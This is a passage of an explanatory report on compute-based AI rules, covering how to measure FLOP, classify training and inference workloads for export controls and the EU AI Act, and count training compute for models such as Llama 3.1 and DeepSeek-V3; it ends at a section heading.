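# Classifying AI training workloads and specifying chips and clusters for compute-based rules

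## What compute rules measure

Compute-based rules are laws, export controls and reporting duties that apply to artificial intelligence (AI) once a quantity of computing passes a limit. "Compute" means computing power and the hardware that supplies it. Depending on the rule, the quantity may be the amount of arithmetic that went into one AI model, the speed of one chip, the combined speed of thousands of chips, or the capacity a customer rents in someone else's data center.

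The case for regulating AI through its hardware is that compute is easier to control than the other inputs, data and algorithms. Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024) point out in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* that people can easily share data and algorithms, whereas chips are physical objects that come from a handful of suppliers. Large training jobs need thousands of these chips, in buildings that draw a great deal of power, so an authority can find the hardware, count it and keep it from particular buyers. More compute also tends to improve general-purpose models predictably. But Sastry and colleagues acknowledge that some specialised systems perform impressively in a narrow field on far less compute than the largest models use. The amount of compute is therefore only a rough proxy for a model's capability or danger.

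### Operations, speed and number formats

A neural network, the kind of program behind most recent progress in AI, consists of a very large set of adjustable numbers, called weights, and a procedure for combining them with an input. Nearly all of this procedure is multiplication and addition. Each multiplication or addition is one floating-point operation, or FLOP, so multiplying a weight by an input and adding the product to a running total takes 2 FLOP.

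FLOP measures an amount of work, and FLOP/s, or operations per second, measures speed. The usual spellings make the two easy to confuse. The chip designer NVIDIA gives speeds in "teraFLOPS", where the capital S means "per second", while Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, gives the total work behind a model in "FLOPs", where the small s marks the plural. A rule needs FLOP to limit a training run and FLOP/s to limit a chip, and it is meaningless if it mixes them up.

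NVIDIA's H100, a chip for data centres, has a peak speed of about 989 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers and 1,979 trillion on 8-bit numbers. The company's product page lists double these speeds, 1,979 trillion for 16-bit formats and 3,958 trillion for 8-bit ones. According to a footnote in NVIDIA's datasheet, the listed speeds assume "sparsity", a shortcut in which the chip skips weights that the developer has set to zero in a fixed pattern. Ordinary calculation, known as dense, gains nothing from it. The same table lists 34 trillion operations per second on 64-bit numbers, which scientists use for precise simulations. The highest of these figures for the H100 is more than a hundred times the lowest.

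The bits in these figures are the binary digits that hold each number. Sixteen bits can represent 65,536 different values, eight bits 256 and four bits only 16. Using fewer bits means coarser rounding, but the numbers take less storage and the chip can process them faster. According to NVIDIA's architecture white paper, moving from 16 to 8 bits on the H100 halves the storage and doubles the speed. Neural networks tolerate a good deal of rounding, and the H100's software can switch between 8-bit and 16-bit calculation from layer to layer within one job. The H100 can't do matrix arithmetic in 4 bits, but newer chips can. A plain count of operations gives a 4-bit multiplication the same weight as a 16-bit one. US export controls adjust for the difference by multiplying a chip's speed by the bit length, in a measure called total processing performance (TPP).

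A chip's peak speed is the rate at which it could compute if its circuits were never idle. In real jobs, they are sometimes idle while data arrives from memory or other chips, or while engineers restart a failed job. Utilisation is the share of peak speed that a job achieves. At an illustrative utilisation of 40 per cent, one H100 performs about 396 trillion 16-bit operations per second, or 3.4 × 10¹⁹ FLOP in a day, and a thousand of them perform about 10²⁴ FLOP in 30 days. At 20 per cent, they would perform half as many. A chip's datasheet lists its peak speed, but only the people running a job have direct knowledge of its utilisation.

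### Training and inference

Training adjusts a model's weights in steps until its outputs fit the training data. A large run repeats the same step many thousands of times.

A step begins with the forward pass. The model takes a batch of examples, such as stretches of text, and computes a prediction for each. A formula then scores how far the predictions missed, and this score is the loss. In the backward pass the program works from the loss back through the layers of the network. For every weight it computes the gradient, which is the rate at which the loss would change if that weight changed slightly. Last comes the weight update, which in its simplest form is:

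new weight = old weight − (learning rate × gradient)

The learning rate is a small number that the developer chooses, so that each step moves the weights only a little.

The backward pass takes roughly twice as much computation as the forward pass. In the forward pass, each layer does one large multiplication, of its inputs by its weights. The backward pass needs two multiplications of about the same size per layer, one to compute the gradients of the layer's weights and one to compute the signal passed to the previous layer. Updating the weights adds little computation because it takes only a few operations per weight per step, while the two passes use the weights again for every token (a word or piece of a word) in the batch.

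Inference is the use of a trained model to answer questions, write code or label images. It runs only the forward pass because the weights are not being updated, so it needs about a third as much arithmetic per token as training. Inference can still use more compute in total than training, since many copies of a popular model may run for months.

Sastry and colleagues explain that the amount of computation in a training run depends on the design of the model, the number of weights, the volume of data, the number of times the developer reuses that data and the training algorithm. None of these is visible from outside a data centre, but the timing of the chips' activity is. When many chips share a run, each commonly processes its own part of the batch, and the chips then combine their gradients before the update. Bursts of arithmetic therefore alternate with bursts of network traffic, and an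 operator might use that pattern to recognise training without reading the customer's code.

### From the chip to the data centre

NVIDIA sells servers that hold eight H100 chips each, and operators stack these servers in racks. NVIDIA's white paper describes 32 of the servers, with 256 chips in total, as a "scalable unit". A cluster is a set of chips networked so that they can work on one job, and it may contain one such unit or hundreds. The data centre is the building, including its power supply and cooling, and it may house several clusters. NVIDIA advertises the 256-chip unit at one exaFLOP (10¹⁸ operations per second) on the 8-bit sparse measure, but it reaches only about a quarter of that on the 16-bit dense measure.

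Arithmetic speed is only one of the properties that determine what these machines can do. Another is memory capacity, which limits how much of a model fits on a chip. A model with 70 billion weights takes up 140 gigabytes at 16 bits per weight, so it needs at least two H100s, which have 80 gigabytes each. At 8 bits per weight, it takes up 70 gigabytes and just fits on one. Training takes several times more memory, because the chips must also hold the gradients, the intermediate results of the forward pass and the records used to compute each update.

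Memory bandwidth is the rate at which the chip can fetch those numbers, which is 3.35 terabytes per second on the H100. The chip can perform 989 trillion operations per second, or about 295 in the time it takes to fetch one byte. When it writes an answer for a single user, one token at a time, each 16-bit weight occupies two bytes and is used in one multiplication and one addition, or one operation per byte. The arithmetic circuits are therefore idle more than 99 per cent of the time. Operators reduce this idle time by serving many users at once, so that each fetched weight is used in more operations. The problem rarely occurs in this form during training, because thousands of tokens share every fetch. A chip with modest arithmetic speed and fast memory can therefore be good at inference and poor at training, and a rule based only on peak arithmetic speed will misrepresent what it can do.

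Interconnect is the wiring between chips. Within a server, NVIDIA's own link carries 900 gigabytes per second to and from each H100, about a quarter of the rate at which the chip reads its own memory. The standard connection to the rest of the server carries 128 gigabytes per second. Links between buildings carry even less per chip, and the gradients exchanged in every training step have to pass through the slowest link. Developers therefore usually keep a cluster in one place, although Sastry and colleagues use "cluster" for any computing that can be viewed as a single system, wherever its parts are.

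### Five objects of regulation

A compute rule must specify what it applies to as well as the quantity it measures. It can apply to a training run or to a model, which is the product of one or more successive runs. The developer holds the records of both. It can also apply to a chip, whose maker publishes most of the relevant figures before the first sale, or to a cluster, which the owner can rearrange by moving cables. Finally, it can apply to a customer's access to computing, which exists only as a contract and a connection.

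What a rule regulates determines what falls outside it, as US export controls on advanced chips show. These controls, administered by the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), apply when somebody ships a chip. According to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026), BIS had advised that providing computing capacity as a service fell outside its regulations, because the provider sends the user no goods, software or technology. That left open whether a Chinese company that could not buy a chip could rent time on one in a third country.

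In November 2026 BIS (2026) issued an interim final rule to stop companies from using such arrangements to get round the chip controls. According to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026), whether the rule applies depends on how much computing a data centre, or several linked ones, provides to a company with its headquarters or ultimate parent in China or certain other places. Chips that have been in a foreign data centre for years can come under the rule, with no change to the hardware, if the operator starts renting them to such a customer.

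The table names one rule for each object. Ansari discusses the European rule and the older American ones. A notice in the Federal Register (2026) shows that the chip classification was still in use in April 2026. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) gives the date the newest rule took effect.

| Object | A rule that attaches to it | Status |
|---|---|---|
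| Training run | US Executive Order 14110: reports by developers | Revoked January 2025 |
| Model | EU AI Act: duties for general-purpose models | In force |
| Chip | US export classification 3A090 | In force |
| Cluster | US Executive Order 14110: reports on large clusters | Revoked January 2025 |
| Customer's access | US interim final rule on remote access | In force since 19 November 2026 |

### What a good definition must do

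*Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (Reuel, Bucknall et al., 2025) describes two technical problems that stand in the way of such rules, one of which is specifying hardware. Reuel and colleagues call compute governance "a blunt instrument" and cite the US restrictions on a broad range of high-end chips. A better specification would cover the chips and clusters that matter for industrial-scale AI and leave out the vast majority of other computers. Writing one requires knowing how speed, memory capacity, memory bandwidth and interconnect each affect a chip's suitability for different AI jobs, which they regard as unsettled. They also leave open how efficiently developers can train a model across distant clusters, and how much they lose by "slicing", which means replacing a few powerful chips with many weaker ones of the same total peak speed.

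The other problem is to classify workloads, the jobs that run on the hardware. An H100 that trains a language model this week may serve users or simulate the climate next week, and a duty to report training runs applies only to the training. Cloud companies already keep high-level records of their customers and the machines those customers use. Reuel and colleagues ask whether anyone can use such records to tell what kind of job is running and whether it exceeds a legal limit, while keeping the customer's data private.

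Their discussion suggests four tests for any definition on which a rule depends: it should be measurable, narrow, hard to game and durable.

Chips are easier to measure than the computation that went into a particular model. An inspector can count chips and look up their peak speeds, but the computation depends on utilisation and running time, which the inspector can only get from the developer's logs. This difference helps reconcile two claims in the literature. Sastry and colleagues hold that people can easily measure, report and verify computing power. Ansari finds that the European Union, the United States and the United Kingdom all rely on figures that companies report about themselves, and that none has an independent technical means of checking them.

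Narrow rules protect people who have nothing to do with the risk. NVIDIA markets the H100 for genome sequencing and climate modelling as well as for AI, so even a list of the best AI chips covers some ordinary scientific computing. Sastry and colleagues recommend that regulators exclude small-scale AI computing and all non-AI computing. One reason is privacy. Reuel and colleagues warn that tools for monitoring advanced hardware could also be used to surveil people who use it lawfully.

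NVIDIA's A800 is a well-known example of gaming a compute rule. NVIDIA sold the chip after the United States restricted advanced chips in October 2022. It complied with the limits but could still perform complex AI tasks, and it was a top seller in China until the US government revised the controls a year later. Reuel and colleagues mention that customers could game workload rules by adding noise to their use of the machines, or by splitting one job among several accounts, providers or clusters. Making a limit easier to measure can also make it easier to game, because when everyone can check a limit from a datasheet, chip designers know exactly how to stay within it.

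Durability is the hardest of the four to achieve with a fixed number. Ansari reports that the training compute of the largest systems has doubled about every six months. At that pace, a limit set at the size of today's largest run would be one-sixteenth the size of the largest run two years later. Workload definitions also become outdated, because new chips, software and algorithms change the traces a training job leaves. Sastry and colleagues therefore want regulators to revisit the list of controlled technologies periodically.

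## Sorting workloads by type

A rule that applies only to training requires a way to distinguish training from other jobs that run on the same chips. *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) proposes a method for companies that rent out computing power. The company would first separate AI jobs from other jobs, then assign each AI job to a stage in a model's life. In the design stage, researchers try out model designs, algorithms and datasets. Training, in this scheme, means pre-training, the long first run on a large dataset. Enhancement, or post-training, is the later refinement of the model on smaller datasets. Deployment is the use of the finished model.

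These stages suit a job that concerns one model at one point in its life. They fit badly when a large model writes exercises for training a small one, because that job both uses the large model and helps train the small one. The design stage is also mixed, because researchers both train and test trial models in it. A rule-writer can sort most such cases by asking whether a job is an AI workload, whether it changes a model's weights, whether its output is used to train a model, and whether it serves users. The table gives the usual answers, and some jobs get more than one yes.

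| Workload | Changes weights? | Output goes into training? | Serves users? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small experiments | Yes, but the developer usually discards them | Rarely | No |
| Pre-training | Yes | No | No |
| Fine-tuning | Yes | No | No |
| Reinforcement learning | Yes | Yes, of the same model | No |
| Distillation | Yes, the small model's | Yes, the large model's output | No |
| Synthetic data generation | No | Yes | No |
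| Evaluation | No | Sometimes | No |
| Deployment | No | Sometimes | Yes |
| Simulation and graphics | No | Sometimes | Sometimes |

### AI and other work

The type of chip is not enough to determine whether a job is AI. Data-centre chips built for AI also run scientific simulations and render graphics. Conversely, *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) reports that some customers have bought large numbers of NVIDIA's gaming chips and connected them to train AI, in breach of the company's terms. Gaming chips can be cheaper, and some fall outside export controls.

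A simulation calculates, step by step, how a physical system such as the atmosphere or a protein in water changes. Large simulations commonly assign each chip a region of the system, and the chips exchange boundary values after every step. This can look a lot like training, because in both cases many linked chips work steadily for days and exchange data in regular bursts. Ansari, in the paper on hardware-level governance, warns that electricity use alone can't separate AI training from climate simulation, molecular dynamics or financial modelling. The number format is a better clue, because many simulations need 64-bit numbers and neural networks almost never do. In graphics work, a chip can draw one frame of a film with little information about the others, so the chips exchange little data. Heim and colleagues think a cloud company can probably tell both simulation and graphics work from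 AI by properties it can already observe.

The line between AI and scientific workloads is less clear when scientists use neural networks. A weather service might train a network on years of output from its old simulation, then use the network to make forecasts. Running the network is AI inference, although the public gets the same product as before. The old simulation isn't AI, but it produced the training data. A rule meant to exempt science has to specify whether it exempts a purpose (forecasting the weather) or a kind of arithmetic (solving physical equations). Only an exemption by purpose would cover the network.

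### Jobs that change the weights

Pre-training is the easiest AI workload to recognise. Heim and colleagues expected the largest runs of 2024 to use tens of thousands of chips at a fairly constant load, with fixed patterns of communication between the chips and little traffic to outside networks. They judge that cloud companies can probably detect large-scale pre-training and large-scale inference. That judgement does not cover smaller kinds of training, which are the hardest to identify.

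Small experiments use the same loop of forward pass, backward pass and update as pre-training. A developer planning a big run first trains many small models to compare designs, on anything from one chip to a few hundred, and usually keeps the measurements and discards the weights. These jobs differ from pre-training mainly in size, so a rule needs a cut-off, and its effect depends on whether it applies to each model or to the total. A thousand experiments of 10²² operations each add up to 10²⁵, the figure at which the EU AI Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk, although each model used only a thousandth of that. Billing records won't distinguish one large run from several small ones because, as Heim and colleagues explain, a customer can use the same number of rented chip-hours for either.

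Classifying a job by what it does while it runs is safer than exempting any run whose weights the developer discards. Nobody knows whether the weights will be discarded until the run is over, and a developer who liked the result of an "experiment" could keep them. The rule can still let the developer show afterwards that the weights no longer exist.

Fine-tuning continues the training of an existing model on a smaller dataset, for example to make it follow instructions or write in the style of a law firm. It takes about as much computation per token as pre-training but uses far fewer tokens. Caputo (2025), in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier*, put the pre-training data of leading models at around 15 trillion tokens. Fine-tuning such a model on 1.5 billion tokens would take one ten-thousandth of the computation. Some methods freeze the original weights and train only a small set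 of added ones. The chips then don't compute gradients for the frozen weights, though they must still pass the error signal back through the layers, so the computation per token falls to roughly two-thirds of that in ordinary training. A definition of fine-tuning should cover weights that a developer adds as well as changes to existing weights, because otherwise it would miss these methods.

Distillation trains a small model, the student, to imitate the outputs of a large one, the teacher. Ansari lists it, with fine-tuning, among the techniques that developers could use to get round limits on training compute. It could serve this purpose because most of the computation can be inference by the teacher, whose weights never change. If the teacher has ten times as many weights as the student, its forward pass on each token takes ten times as much compute as the student's. Training the student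 on that token takes three times as much compute as the student's forward pass, so the teacher's inference makes up about 77 per cent of the total. An observer who looked only for weight updates would find the remaining 23 per cent. This total excludes the teacher's own training, which may have taken far more compute than the distillation and which another company may have done.

### Reinforcement learning

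In reinforcement learning, a model learns from its own attempts. It generates several answers to a problem, such as pieces of code or mathematical proofs. Another model or an ordinary program then scores them, for instance by running the code against a set of tests. The developer updates the weights to make high-scoring answers more likely, and the cycle repeats with the new weights. Only the update changes the model. Generating the answers is inference, and so is scoring them when a model does it.

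The fewer attempts the model learns from, the more of the job looks like inference. Generating a token takes one unit of arithmetic and learning from it takes three, so if the model learns from every attempt, generation is a quarter of the arithmetic. Some developers keep only the best few attempts. If they keep one in eight, generation rises to 73 per cent.

Generation takes an even larger share of chip time, because memory speed often limits generation but rarely limits updates. For illustration, the table uses assumed speeds of 10 per cent of peak during generation and 40 per cent during updates.

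| Attempts the model learns from | Generation's share of arithmetic | Generation's share of chip time |
|---|---|---|
| All | 25% | 57% |
| One in eight | 73% | 91% |

The developer can also run the two parts in different places. One group of chips generates and scores attempts, sends them to a second group that updates the model, and periodically receives the new weights. The first group computes no gradients, so a cloud company that hosted only those chips would have good reason to classify the job as inference. Another company that hosted only the second group would see a training job much smaller than the real one.

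For this reason, a rule should define reinforcement learning as the whole cycle and make the developer, who can see all of it, responsible for reporting it. A cloud company can still report what its own chips do, but someone has to combine the information about each part. Heim and colleagues suggest that providers collect declarations from large customers about the jobs they run and check them against technical data. Declarations are especially useful here because a customer can disclose that a cluster running inference is part of a training run.

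### Jobs that make data or judge a model

Synthetic data generation uses a model to write material for later training, such as textbook passages, worked solutions or conversations. Physically, it is inference, but no customer is waiting for an answer, so the operator can process very large batches and keep the chips busier than a chatbot would. The output goes to the developer's own storage, so the cluster may exchange as little data with the internet as a pre-training cluster does.

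Inference that generates training data counts as part of training only because of its purpose, which can change. A company may serve a coding assistant to paying users, save the conversations, and decide a year later to train on them. The inference was deployment when it ran. If a rule reclassifies it once the data enters a training set, the company must keep records of all its inference in case some of it later counts. If the rule goes by the purpose at the time, a developer can generate training data under the label of a product and claim afterwards that it only later decided to train on it. A workable compromise is to count generation that the developer undertook mainly to produce training data, and to leave out conversations that real users started for their own purposes. This still depends on the developer's records, because the chips perform the same operations in both cases.

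Evaluation means running a model on test questions to measure what it can do or how safely it behaves. It uses only forward passes, in short bursts, and the results go to people. When the developer uses the scores to decide which of several versions to train further, evaluation starts to resemble training. When the scores feed directly into an update to the model, it is the scoring step of reinforcement learning. One practical reason to count only this last case as training is that adding safety tests to a model's training total would give a developer close to the limit an incentive to run fewer of them.

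### Deployment and training that never ends

Deployment has the second most recognisable profile, after pre-training. The operator runs many copies of the model, each on one chip or a few, and the load rises and falls with the number of users. Data flows in and out of the data centre all day. Heim and colleagues note that inference compute is related to how many copies are running and how fast they work, so it gives some indication of the scale of harm a dangerous model could do.

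In continual training, the developer keeps updating a model with new data, perhaps every night, while people use the latest version. The distinction between training and deployment doesn't hold here, because it assumes that one stops before the other starts. Ansari (2026) observes in *Beyond Training* that current thresholds impose duties on the developer when a training run is complete. A model that is updated every night never reaches that point. If each update takes 10²² operations, the updates alone reach 10²⁵ after 1,000 nights, or a little under three years, though no single night's update looks like a large training run.

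A rule can handle repeated updates by keeping a running total of compute for each line of descent, so that every update adds to the total of the model it started from. The rule must also define when a new version is different enough to need fresh tests. It could require a report whenever the total has grown by a set proportion, and also at fixed intervals, which are crude but easy to check.

### A lower limit for biological data

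The revoked US Executive Order 14110 set a lower reporting threshold for models trained primarily on biological sequence data, such as DNA or protein sequences. Developers had to report these models if training used more than 10²³ operations, compared with 10²⁶ for other models. At 40 per cent utilisation, about a hundred H100 chips could reach the lower threshold in a month, while reaching the general threshold in the same time would take about a hundred thousand.

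The lower figure accounts for specialised models, which can be powerful with little compute and in biology may be used to design pathogens and toxins. But the two limits distinguish jobs by their data, the property outsiders are least able to see. A network that learns protein sequences can have the same design as one that learns English and use the chips in the same way. According to Heim and colleagues, a cloud company can't currently verify what kind of data a customer trains on without looking at the customer's code or data. They suggest that providers might one day check customers' reports about their data through confidential computing, in which a protected part of the chip lets customers prove a chosen fact about a job and keep the rest private.

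The word "primarily" is also hard to apply. A developer could mix protein sequences with an equal amount of ordinary text and argue that neither predominates. A developer could also train a general model on text with 10²⁵ operations, then fine-tune it on biological data with 10²². If the test counts all of the model's training, biological data accounts for about 0.1 per cent of the computation, and neither limit applies. Yet the fine-tuned model may be more useful to a biologist than a model trained only on biological data with 10²³ operations. A clearer test would apply the limit to the number of operations used to train on biological data, regardless of the model's other training.

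### The exemption for recommender systems

The American export rule of November 2026 on remote access to chips separates jobs by purpose, making an exception for "commercial recommender systems". The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) explains that such systems, which online retailers and social media companies use, do not pose the same threat to national security.

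The definition quoted in Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) covers AI tools "exclusively designed and exclusively used to rank, filter, or suggest" the goods, services or content a business offers its users. The tools must work from user behaviour, transaction history or the attributes of the items. The data centre must provide the computing exclusively for such systems, and someone must submit an online report.

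A traditional recommender fits the definition easily. It holds a list of numbers for every customer and every product, and a fairly small network compares them to predict what the customer will buy. Nobody could use it to write malware. The definition is harder to apply when the recommender contains a general language model. For example, a Chinese retailer might rent chips in another country, download a general language model with public weights, and fine-tune it on purchase histories until it returns a ranked list of products.

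The retailer meets the condition on use if it does nothing else with the model, and purchase histories are among the permitted inputs. The condition on design is harder to settle, because the retailer designed its finished tool only to rank products, while the company that made the underlying model designed it to write, translate and program. Whether the exemption applies therefore depends on whether the "tool" is just the finished recommender or also includes what the model inside it was originally designed to do. The quoted words allow both readings.

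The Bureau of Industry and Security's reason for the exemption favours the stricter reading. Fine-tuning may leave much of the model's general ability intact, and chips that can run it as a recommender can also run it as a programming assistant. But the stricter reading would deny the exemption to a harmless product because of where its weights came from. If retailers come to build most recommenders on language models, the exemption would cover very little.

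Small changes to the example make it easier to decide. A shopping assistant that also explains how to repair a bicycle is not exclusively used to rank, filter or suggest. If the retailer pre-trains its own language model from scratch and intends it only for recommendations, the condition on design is easier to meet. But the run then looks to the data centre like any other language model pre-training, and the data centre has only the customer's word for its purpose.

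Morrison Foerster notes that the control also covers a switch from a permitted use to a prohibited one after the chips arrive, even if the person holding them took no part in the original export. A data centre that relies on the exemption will presumably have to notice if its customer replaces the recommender with a chatbot. It would be safer to exempt systems that can only choose from a fixed list of items. An engineer could check that limit in the software that serves the model, without deciding what it was designed for.

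### Is the line between training and inference still useful?

Ansari argues against relying on the line on the grounds that capability increasingly comes from what happens after training. A model can produce many answers and choose among them, or reason at length before it replies. Developers can add scaffolding, a program that gives the model tools and a lasting memory and lets it work through a task in steps. They can also compress abilities that once needed a data centre into a model that runs on a personal computer. Neither the EU's threshold nor the former American one covers inference. Ansari cites Pistillo and Villalobos, who list four ways to reach advanced capability below a training limit. Only one of them, using unusually large amounts of inference, requires no further training.

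Ansari uses hypothetical figures to illustrate the size of the gap. A capability might need 10²⁶ training operations in a model that answers at once, but perhaps only 10²⁴ in one that makes up the difference at inference. A model with 70 billion weights needs about 1.4 × 10¹⁴ operations to write a 1,000-token answer. If it has to make a hundred attempts at every question, the extra inference uses up the saving in training after about 7 billion questions. A company with a popular product would reach that number and might do better to train the larger model. Someone with a hundred questions about a weapon would never reach it, so the exchange favours some of the users the threshold is meant to guard against.

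Caputo reached a similar conclusion in January 2025, when press reports suggested that the largest developers were disappointed with their latest pre-training runs and were turning to models that reason before they answer. The EU Act counts the cumulative compute used for training, and Caputo doubted that this phrase would cover the new source of capability unless regulators interpreted it very broadly. Caputo acknowledged that experts disagreed about whether pre-training had reached a limit. The argument also fails to separate training a model to reason from letting a finished model reason for longer, as the classification above does. Developers teach models to reason at length largely through reinforcement learning, which changes the weights and is training under any sensible definition. A rule that counts the whole cycle of reinforcement learning would therefore capture part of what Caputo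 feared would be missed, but not the gains from longer reasoning by a finished model.

There are still good reasons to keep the line between training and inference. Caputo credits rules based on pre-training with focusing on a few rich companies and keeping the burden off ordinary users. Ansari would also keep training thresholds as a first screen for models that deserve a closer look. A training run is a long job by a customer the provider can identify, whereas inference arrives as a huge number of small requests, many from other programs. Ansari warns that monitoring these requests one by one intrudes on users' privacy in a way that monitoring training runs does not. Once compression lets a model fit on a personal computer, no cloud company sees the inference, and training may have been the last stage at which a regulator had a single, known party to deal with.

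The case for separating training from inference is strongest when training is what brings a model under a rule. It is weakest when regulators treat everything outside training as harmless, because many kinds of inference either feed a training run or determine how capable the finished model is in practice. A developer could report its training runs, including the generation done within them, and then test the model with as much inference as a determined user could afford.

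The November 2026 export rule largely does not distinguish training from inference. The Bureau of Industry and Security describes the rule's target as computing that companies could use for "training or running" advanced models, so a customer gains nothing by showing that its job is inference. Showing that the job is a recommender does help a great deal, which gives Chinese companies a reason to describe their work that way and leaves foreign data centres to judge whether the description is true.

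## Counting the computation behind a model

Once a rule-writer has settled which jobs count as training, someone, usually the developer, has to calculate how much computation they use. The developer can work from the model and its data or from the chips and how long they ran. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) noted that there was no standard method at the time and suggested following guidance from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body.

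An annex to the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) gives detailed instructions for counting the computation behind a model. Only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the AI Act authoritatively, but the Commission bases its enforcement on these guidelines and has had the power to fine developers since August 2026.

### From the model

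For each token, the forward pass takes 2 operations per weight, a multiplication and an addition, and the backward pass takes about 4. Training therefore takes about 6 operations per weight per token:

C ≈ 6 × P × D

C is the training compute in FLOP, P is the number of parameters (here, the same as weights), and D is the number of tokens.

Meta's Llama 3.1 405B is a convenient example because the company published the inputs. In *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), Meta gives 405 billion parameters and 15.6 trillion training tokens:

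6 × (405 × 10⁹) × (15.6 × 10¹²) ≈ 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP

Meta states the same total, and *GPAI Sicherheitsstandards*, an article in a German trade magazine, reports that Austria's regulator RTR does too. This agreement is weak confirmation, since anyone who starts from Meta's inputs will get the same total.

D is the number of tokens the model processes, including repeats. In one of the Commission's examples, a developer trains a model with 2.6 billion parameters on 61 billion tokens, repeated 164 times, for a total of about 10 trillion tokens. That gives roughly 1.5 × 10²³ FLOP. Using the size of the dataset for D would give less than a hundredth of that.

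The formula 6PD also leaves out some arithmetic. Nearly all current language models are transformers, which compare each token with the earlier tokens in its context (the stretch of text the model can see at once). 6PD doesn't count these comparisons because they multiply tokens by one another and involve no weights. The number of operations they take depends on the context length, *s*, and the model's width, *d*, which is how many numbers represent each token inside the network. A typical layer has about 12*d*² weights, so its forward pass takes about 24*d*² operations per token, not counting the comparisons. On average, the model compares a token with half the context, which takes about 2*sd* operations. The omitted operations therefore equal about *s*/(12*d*) of the counted ones.

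Llama 3.1 405B has a width of 16,384. The omission is about 4 per cent with a context of 8,192 tokens, which hardly matters, but 67 per cent with a context of 131,072 tokens. A developer who does a lot of training on long documents therefore needs a fuller count. The Commission's guidelines include a test for when 6PD is safe, but it compares a twelfth of the context length with the number of parameters, apparently by mistake, instead of with the width. As written, the test would pass a model with a billion parameters and a context of several billion tokens.

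### From the hardware

The other method needs no knowledge of the model's design:

C = N × L × H × U

N is the number of chips, L the time they ran in seconds, H the peak speed of one chip in FLOP/s and U the average utilisation. If the developer uses more than one type of chip, the Commission asks for an average peak speed weighted by the number of chips of each type. If the number of chips changes during the run, the developer calculates each period separately and adds the results.

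Meta's model card for Llama 3.1 lists 30.84 million H100-hours for the 405B model, which is N × L. This equals 1.11 × 10¹¹ chip-seconds. At the H100's peak of 989 trillion dense 16-bit operations per second, the chips could have performed 1.10 × 10²⁶ FLOP in that time. The count from the model was 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP, so the implied utilisation is about 35 per cent.

Meta reported utilisation of 38 to 43 per cent for the configurations it used in pre-training. Utilisation calculated from total chip-hours should be somewhat lower, because Meta measured its figures while the chips were training, whereas the total can also include time lost to faults and restarts. Meta recorded 466 interruptions in one 54-day period, although the chips spent more than 90 per cent of that time on effective training. If utilisation is 41 per cent while the job runs and the job runs 90 per cent of the time, overall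 utilisation is 37 per cent, close to the figure implied by the chip-hours.

The hardware method is an independent check only if someone has measured U. If a developer calculates utilisation from 6PD and then puts it into the hardware formula, the result is just the 6PD figure again. Guessing U is also risky. The Commission assumed 50 per cent in its own examples, and applying that to Llama's chip-hours would give 5.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP, about 45 per cent too high.

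### Active and total parameters

The Commission defines P as a model's total number of parameters, but it offers 6PD only for "some dense" large language models. A dense model uses every weight for every token. (In a chip's datasheet, "dense" describes arithmetic that doesn't skip zeros.) Many recent models are instead mixtures of experts. Their layers contain many alternative blocks of weights, called experts, and a small network called a router sends each token to a few of them. The active parameters are the only weights used in the arithmetic for a given token.

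DeepSeek-V3, which the Chinese company DeepSeek released in December 2024, has 671 billion parameters, of which 37 billion are active for each token. DeepSeek trained it on 14.8 trillion tokens. With the active parameters, the count is

6 × (37 × 10⁹) × (14.8 × 10¹²) ≈ 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP

Using the model's total parameter count for P gives a training compute estimate of about 6 × 10²⁵ FLOP, six times the EU's threshold of 10²⁵, while using only the active parameters gives about a third of the threshold.

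The chip-hours show which count is right. DeepSeek's technical report gives 2.664 million chip-hours of pre-training on H800s. The H800 is a version of the H100 that NVIDIA made for China, with slower links between chips but the same speed in the number formats used for AI. The table shows what each count implies.

| Parameters counted | Training compute | Implied utilisation, 16-bit peak | Implied utilisation, 8-bit peak |
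|---|---|---|---|
| 37 billion (active) | 3.3 × 10²⁴ | 35% | 17% |
| 671 billion (total) | 6.0 × 10²⁵ | 628% | 314% |

No chip can exceed its peak speed, so the larger count is impossible. The total parameter count is still useful for other purposes, such as estimating how much memory the model needs, but it can't go into the formula for a mixture of experts.

### Number formats, recomputation and failed runs

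DeepSeek did most of the large multiplications in 8-bit numbers, so the table has two columns for utilisation. The Commission tells developers to count all operations equally, whatever the floating-point precision, so the count of 3.3 × 10²⁴ is the same in either format. The US measure of chips, by contrast, multiplies speed by bit length. Under the European method, a developer who switches from 16-bit to 8-bit arithmetic can reach a training limit in about half the time on the same chips.

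The number format can still cause errors in the hardware method, because H and U have to refer to the same peak. If a compliance officer has DeepSeek's chip-hours and a utilisation of 35 per cent measured against the 16-bit peak, but takes H from the datasheet's 8-bit column, the count doubles. If that column also assumes sparsity, as NVIDIA's published table does, it doubles again to about 1.3 × 10²⁵, which puts the model over the EU limit.

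To save memory, developers often discard some of the intermediate results of the forward pass and recompute them when the backward pass needs them. Repeating the whole forward pass adds 2 operations per weight per token, so the chips perform 8PD operations instead of 6PD. The Commission does not count this recomputation, which adds nothing to the finished model, so a developer who uses the chips' operation counters has to subtract it. For a model of 8 × 10²⁴ FLOP, forgetting to do so could give a figure of almost 1.1 × 10²⁵.

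Failed runs are harder to count. The Commission excludes compute that improves a model only through lessons people learn from it, such as compute used for exploratory research on training techniques. By that reasoning, a developer who abandons a run and starts again from scratch can leave out the abandoned run, but one who resumes from a saved copy of the weights has to include all the compute that led up to that copy.

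When a training run crashes, the developer returns to the last saved copy of the model and repeats the steps since then. The Commission has no specific rule for the lost steps, but they did not contribute to the final weights, so the natural reading is to exclude them. The model-based count excludes them automatically if D includes only the tokens that led to the final weights. The hardware-based count includes them unless someone subtracts them.

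### What the Commission tells developers to add up

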